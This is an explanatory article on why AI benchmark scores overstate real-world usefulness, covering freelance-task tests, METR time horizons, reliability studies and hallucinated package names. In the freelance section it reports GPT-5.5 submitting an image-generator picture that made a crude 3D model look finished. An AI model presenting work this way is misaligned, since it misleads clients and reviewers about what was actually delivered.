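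The kind of work seems to matter more. Most GDPval tasks call for a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, which a language model can produce by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models, animation, architectural drawings or audio. To do these well, a model has to operate graphical software and detect when the result looks or sounds wrong. Visual perception is among the weakest abilities of current models, as the tests with clocks and coffee mugs showed.

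The scoring also differs, although both tests count a tie as a success for the AI. In GDPval, a clear and well-organized report can make up for a small weakness elsewhere, but a freelance client may need every part of the order to be usable. One project asked for an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and all three had to be good.

On that project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Somebody who compared only the pictures might have been satisfied with work that would have disappointed a client who opened the model.

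Automatic grading missed such faults. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four older AI systems matched the human evaluators'. On newer models, its acceptance rates were far too high, at 17.9% instead of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% instead of 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. GDPval's automatic grader also agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

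Poor elicitation is probably not the main reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. In the 2026 runs, each model had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Part of the rise in scores from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore came from the improved harness rather than the models.

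Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that both tests consist of well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks. In most jobs, somebody first has to find out what the client wants and which of the company's files are out of date, so high scores on both tests would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. The Remote Labor Index also gives no credit for a draft that a person could finish in an hour, so a model with a low score may still be useful to a freelancer.

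### One organization's own work

Epoch AI, where Brand and Burnham work, also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models had to gather the necessary background and use the right tools, and that Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

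*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch later tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

The 65% score measures how much of the scoring guide a model satisfied, so it isn't comparable to the 15.8% figure, which measures how many tasks were finished acceptably. The 11 tasks come from one small research organization, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as handling insurance claims. They do show that the usefulness gap still existed in November 2026, even for the models that lead Epoch's overall capabilities index.

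### Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent

Two very large programming projects from 2026 seem hard to reconcile with these findings. The first is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program that runs and tests JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which automatically prevents many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

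The agents worked under Sumner's direction. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the patterns of the old code in the new language, then had it write the conclusions into a guide for the other agents. Sumner read the guide and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Soon after the full run began, agents sharing the same files started running commands that could hide or discard one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had to stop them and change the instructions.

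Up to about 64 agents ran at once. Two other agents reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner monitored the output for most of the 11 days and, when something went wrong, changed the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

Bun also had an unusually good way to check the result. Its existing tests, which number about 60,000 on one operating system, make more than a million separate checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without changes. Sumner merged the rewrite only after every test passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that none had been skipped. Even so, the team later found 19 new faults and has fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

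GitHub's project was larger but slower. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. It made the change in 128 steps, with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions along the way. If those steps contained all the new code, they averaged over 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers must have relied heavily on the tests.

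One engineer drove most of the work of migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, with a team behind the project, but headlines credited it to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. In GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

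#### What two successes can prove

One success is enough to refute the claim that AI agents can't carry out a large software project under expert supervision. To learn how often they succeed, we would also need to know about failed attempts, which companies rarely write about at length. GitHub and Anthropic both sell AI coding tools, so they have another reason to publicize successes.

The two projects were also rewrites, so the old program already defined what the new one should do, and tests could compare the two. Most work has no such specification. The programmers in METR's first trial had to decide what a good change would look like and satisfy a reviewer with unwritten expectations. An agent that can translate half a million lines may still be little help with a 20-line change if nobody has written down what the change should achieve.

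Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand. The programmers in METR's trial made the same kind of guess and overestimated the unaided working time by about half. If Sumner's estimate of three years of engineering work is too high by the same proportion, the true figure is still about two years, far more than 11 days of one person's supervision. Sumner also says the team would never have attempted the rewrite by hand, so the three years were not an actual saving.

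A record that includes failures is a better guide to ordinary performance. In May 2025, Microsoft began using GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the core of its .NET programming platform, which has millions of lines of code. According to daily.dev, the agent submitted 878 changes in ten months, and the team merged 535 of them, or 61%. The team reports a success rate of 67.9%, which presumably excludes changes still awaiting a decision.

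The agent did best at removing and cleaning up old code, where 84.7% of its changes succeeded, and worst at making programs run faster, where 54.5% did. Proper setup instructions raised the overall rate from 41.7% to about 71%. These rates aren't comparable with those from METR's maintainers, because the .NET team chose which tasks to give the agent and could ask for revisions. The rates also don't include the time people spent on rejected changes, which may be considerable, since the team found that reviewing code had become the bottleneck rather than writing it.

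## Whether the gap is narrowing

A trial or audit measures models at one moment. To find out whether models are catching up with the claims about them, researchers have to measure again later, and by then the tests, harnesses and claims have usually changed too.

### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate a change in the models, testers should keep the tasks, conditions and scoring the same. They also need new questions, because the newer model's training data may include the old ones. They can write these to the same specification as the old questions and test both models on them in the same harness.

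Suppose last year's model scored 60% on last year's questions. On new questions, it scores 52% and this year's model scores 70%. The improvement is 18 points, not the 10 points between the 60% and 70% scores. The old model's score may have dropped because it had memorized some of last year's questions or because the new ones are harder, as the GSM-Symbolic variants with larger numbers were. Either way, the 18-point difference is a fair comparison because both models answered the same questions.

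Testers often can't rerun old models, because companies retire them. When METR enlarged its set of software tasks in January 2026, it recalculated results for only 14 of 33 models, partly because others were no longer available (*Time Horizon 1.1*). Many popular comparisons also combine scores from tests run under different conditions. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 came partly from new harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were tested on different versions of AA-Omniscience.

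### Harder tests and bigger claims

When models solve most of a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, which can make it look as though models always fail. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from chemistry to law, was once a standard measure of knowledge. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and the differences may be noise. In early 2025, MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped create a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. Someone who followed only the newest test would have seen the best score drop from about 90% to about 8%, although the models had improved.

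The gap can persist as models improve if the claims about them grow too. Suppose a company's model can reliably do half-hour jobs, and the company advertises it for one-hour jobs. Two years later the model can do four-hour jobs, and the company advertises it for eight-hour ones. The model can now do jobs eight times as long, but the company still advertises it for jobs twice as long as it can do, and the gap has widened from half an hour to four hours.

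Critics are right that the company's marketing is as inflated as ever, even though customers are also right that the product is far more useful. To measure the product's improvement separately from changes in the marketing, we can test newer models against an old claim. By this test, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true within Anthropic, up to a year late.

### Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 to 2026

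*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the exam, reported a best score of 8% on the full set of questions. Understanding AI gives the best score at release as 13.4%, by o3-mini at high effort. Both figures can be right, because o3-mini could not read images and so probably took only the text questions.

By the end of 2025 the best score was about 37%, and by April 2026 Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%, according to Understanding AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

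Fable 5.2 had tools, however, while the models of early 2025 did not. A model that can search the web may look up an obscure fact it would otherwise have to remember or derive, or even find a discussion of the question itself. The 66-point rise therefore reflects both better models and better access to information, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed. For a customer whose model can also use tools, the combined gain may still be the relevant one.

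The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in independent testing. Removing bad questions improves the test, but it also means the 68% isn't comparable with the 8% or the 74.2%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so models can be compared even when older tests have been replaced. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the index as a form of item-response theory, the statistical method that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the known scores.

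In a simplified version, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and a new one has difficulty 3. Model A, with ability 0, scores 50% on the old test and 5% on the new. Model B, with ability 2.2, scores 90% and 31%. Model C scores 73% on the new test and never takes the old one. Its ability must be about 4, so it leads B by nearly as much as B leads A. The comparison between A and C works because B took both tests.

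The resulting number has no everyday meaning. A manager can't tell from a ten-point gain which jobs a model can now do. Any contamination or harness effects in the scores that go into the index also affect the index itself.

METR used this index to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The pace is measured in index points per month, so doubling it means twice as much progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much ability as a point lower down, which is hard to check.

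### METR's time horizons

METR's measure, the time horizon, is easier to interpret because it uses human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with a success rate of 50%.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For tasks without usable human times, it uses estimates. Models then attempt each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

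A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Somebody who knows the code well might finish it much sooner.

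#### From 50% to 80%

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

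In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, and therefore a β of about 0.6.

| Success rate required | 1/p − 1 | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 0.11 | about 18 minutes |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon by about nine-tenths. The last row comes from putting 90% into the formula. METR does not report horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon the more useful figure for deciding how much work to give an agent without review, though a failure rate of one in five is still too high for many jobs.

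The curve also predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and raise the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

#### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

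METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. The times for only five of those 31 come from people who did the tasks, and the rest are estimates. A horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would therefore be extrapolated from shorter tasks.

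Even below 16 hours, the uncertainty is large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the tasks with public solutions, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few optimization tasks, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. The drop could suggest contamination, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization.

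Despite the uncertainty, the trend has surprised people who know the measure well. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, the estimated longest horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 between models released only two and a half months apart, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the forecast was much too conservative.

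#### How fast the horizon is growing

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but the rate depends on the period and the tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, about 7 at 131 days, and about 17 at 89 days. Anyone who extrapolates the trend into next year should therefore say which period they used.

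Changing the task suite also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The models had not changed, so results from different suites may not be directly comparable.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people matter less for the trend than for individual horizons. If people need twice as long as METR estimates for every task, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between two models stays the same, and so does the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling times by as much as 10%, though individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals for the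 harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The researchers don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But steady doubling of the horizon need not mean steady progress in ability, and some of the rapid early growth may have been easier to achieve.

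### Judgment and work inside companies

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real work is messier, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed one set of automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people nevertheless share METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

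*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest measurements, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

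These tasks are harder to grade, and researchers may disagree about what counts as a useful evaluation. Still, zero useful designs is a poor result however strict the graders were. It also fits how developers train reasoning models. They use problems with checkable results, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Naam compared time horizons predicted from the Epoch index with figures on actual use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

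The ratios of 33 and 41 probably exaggerate METR's error. The predictions convert one measure into another, probably using a relationship that METR could not measure well for the strongest models. The companies' employees also work on code and experiments they know well, so their hours aren't equivalent to a newcomer's. But those problems don't obviously explain the slower growth. If Naam's figures are right, models became more useful inside OpenAI during those months but fell further behind what their benchmark results suggested.

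### Reliability over 24 months of releases

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model succeeds at the same task every time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Users can learn to avoid the tasks it always fails, but they can't predict whether a given attempt will succeed on the tasks with mixed results.

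*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), a Princeton University study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their release dates ranged from early 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) to mid-2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, then varied the wording and data formats, deliberately made tools fail, and prompted the models for confidence estimates.

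| Dimension | What the testers measured | Result in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task turn out alike | Still low for outcomes |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives rewording, tool failures and new data formats | Good for failures and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Better calibration, but mixed progress in telling successes from failures |
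| Safety | Whether the model breaks rules, and how much harm it does | Clearly fewer violations |

Over 24 months of releases, language models improved much more in accuracy than in reliability. Their overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

#### How the consistency score works

If a model succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its attempts, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². The final score is the average over all tasks.

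| Successes in five attempts | Outcome consistency | Estimated chance of five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 100% |

Two agents can have the same 60% success rate on ten tasks but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four, its consistency is 1. If the other solves each task in three out of five attempts, its consistency is 0.04. The first is much easier to use, because its owner can give the four tasks it fails to somebody else.

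But a model that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If its successor solves the task four times out of five, consistency falls to 0.36, even though most users would find the successor much better. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Flat consistency over 24 months is therefore compatible with large gains for users. This scoring method may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, although the study attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

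Consistency should rise eventually if models keep improving, since it is about 0.96 when a model has a 99% chance of success on each attempt. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, but point out that the tested models were far from perfect on realistic tasks.

#### What the overall score leaves out

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. This is sensible, but it means the overall score doesn't reflect progress in one of the areas where recent models improved most clearly. The score also leaves out accuracy, so a model can score high without being very useful.

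The study used one harness for each benchmark, and neither was a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. Another AI model judged the safety violations. Where possible, the testers turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so the models may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests.

The results stop at mid-2026, so they don't cover GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Some later evidence shows a similar pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, whose strict score on *Humanity's First Exam* was far below its single-attempt accuracy. That is one measurement on a different test, so it doesn't show whether consistency has improved since the Princeton study.

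### Invented software packages in 2024 and 2026

Researchers have used the same questions more than once to test for one kind of hallucination, in which a language model recommends a code package that doesn't exist. Programmers often install packages from public registries, so an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malware.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated a test that Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had run on models from 2023 and 2024. Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The share of package mentions that referred to a nonexistent package was 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.09% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in the original test, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%.

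The apparent lack of progress at the top over two years is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's flagship, while Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini are small, cheap models. Churilov did not test Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though all three were available by the time of the new test. The two Claude models in the test ran without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at minimal effort.

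The spread did become much narrower. Open models averaged 21.7% in the first test and commercial ones 5.2%, whereas the five newer models are within 1.4 points of one another. However, only one of the five, DeepSeek V3.2, is open, so smaller open models may still be much worse.

Churilov also changed the scoring by checking names against the live registries and removing false alarms, such as correct code that imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The first version of the paper, which used the original study's package lists, had put Haiku at 4.62%. If GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% includes similar false alarms, its true rate was lower, and Haiku did somewhat worse than GPT-4 Turbo. The newer models may also have trained on the prompts, which had been public since January 2025, and this could make their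 rates too low.

Programmers face a risk however that comparison turns out. All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, 25 existed as real packages within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. A coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can correct itself, but if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds.

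### How to check a new claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model can complete week-long software projects, while last year's model managed only a day's work.

1. Write down the exact claim, the date, the model and the success rate. If "can complete" means half the time, the company is describing a 50% horizon, and the length of project that the model completes four times out of five may be only a tenth as long.
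2. Check whether both models took the same test with the same tools, effort and scoring. If they didn't, look for a result from the old model on the new test and measure the improvement from there.
3. Find out whether the questions were public before the new model's training ended. Give more weight to a result on fresh or secret questions.
4. Check that the test includes tasks as hard as the claim describes. If its longest task takes 30 hours, a claim about longer projects is an extrapolation.
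5. Look for repeated attempts and for the cost of failures. A model that fails one time in five may be a good assistant if somebody checks its work, and a bad choice for issuing refunds on its own.
6. Try the model on about ten jobs from your own work, chosen before you see how it does. Run each job five times, and record how long you spend checking and repairing the results. Keep the jobs private and repeat the test with the next model. With only ten jobs, one extra success could easily be luck, but a rise from three to nine would be hard to dismiss.
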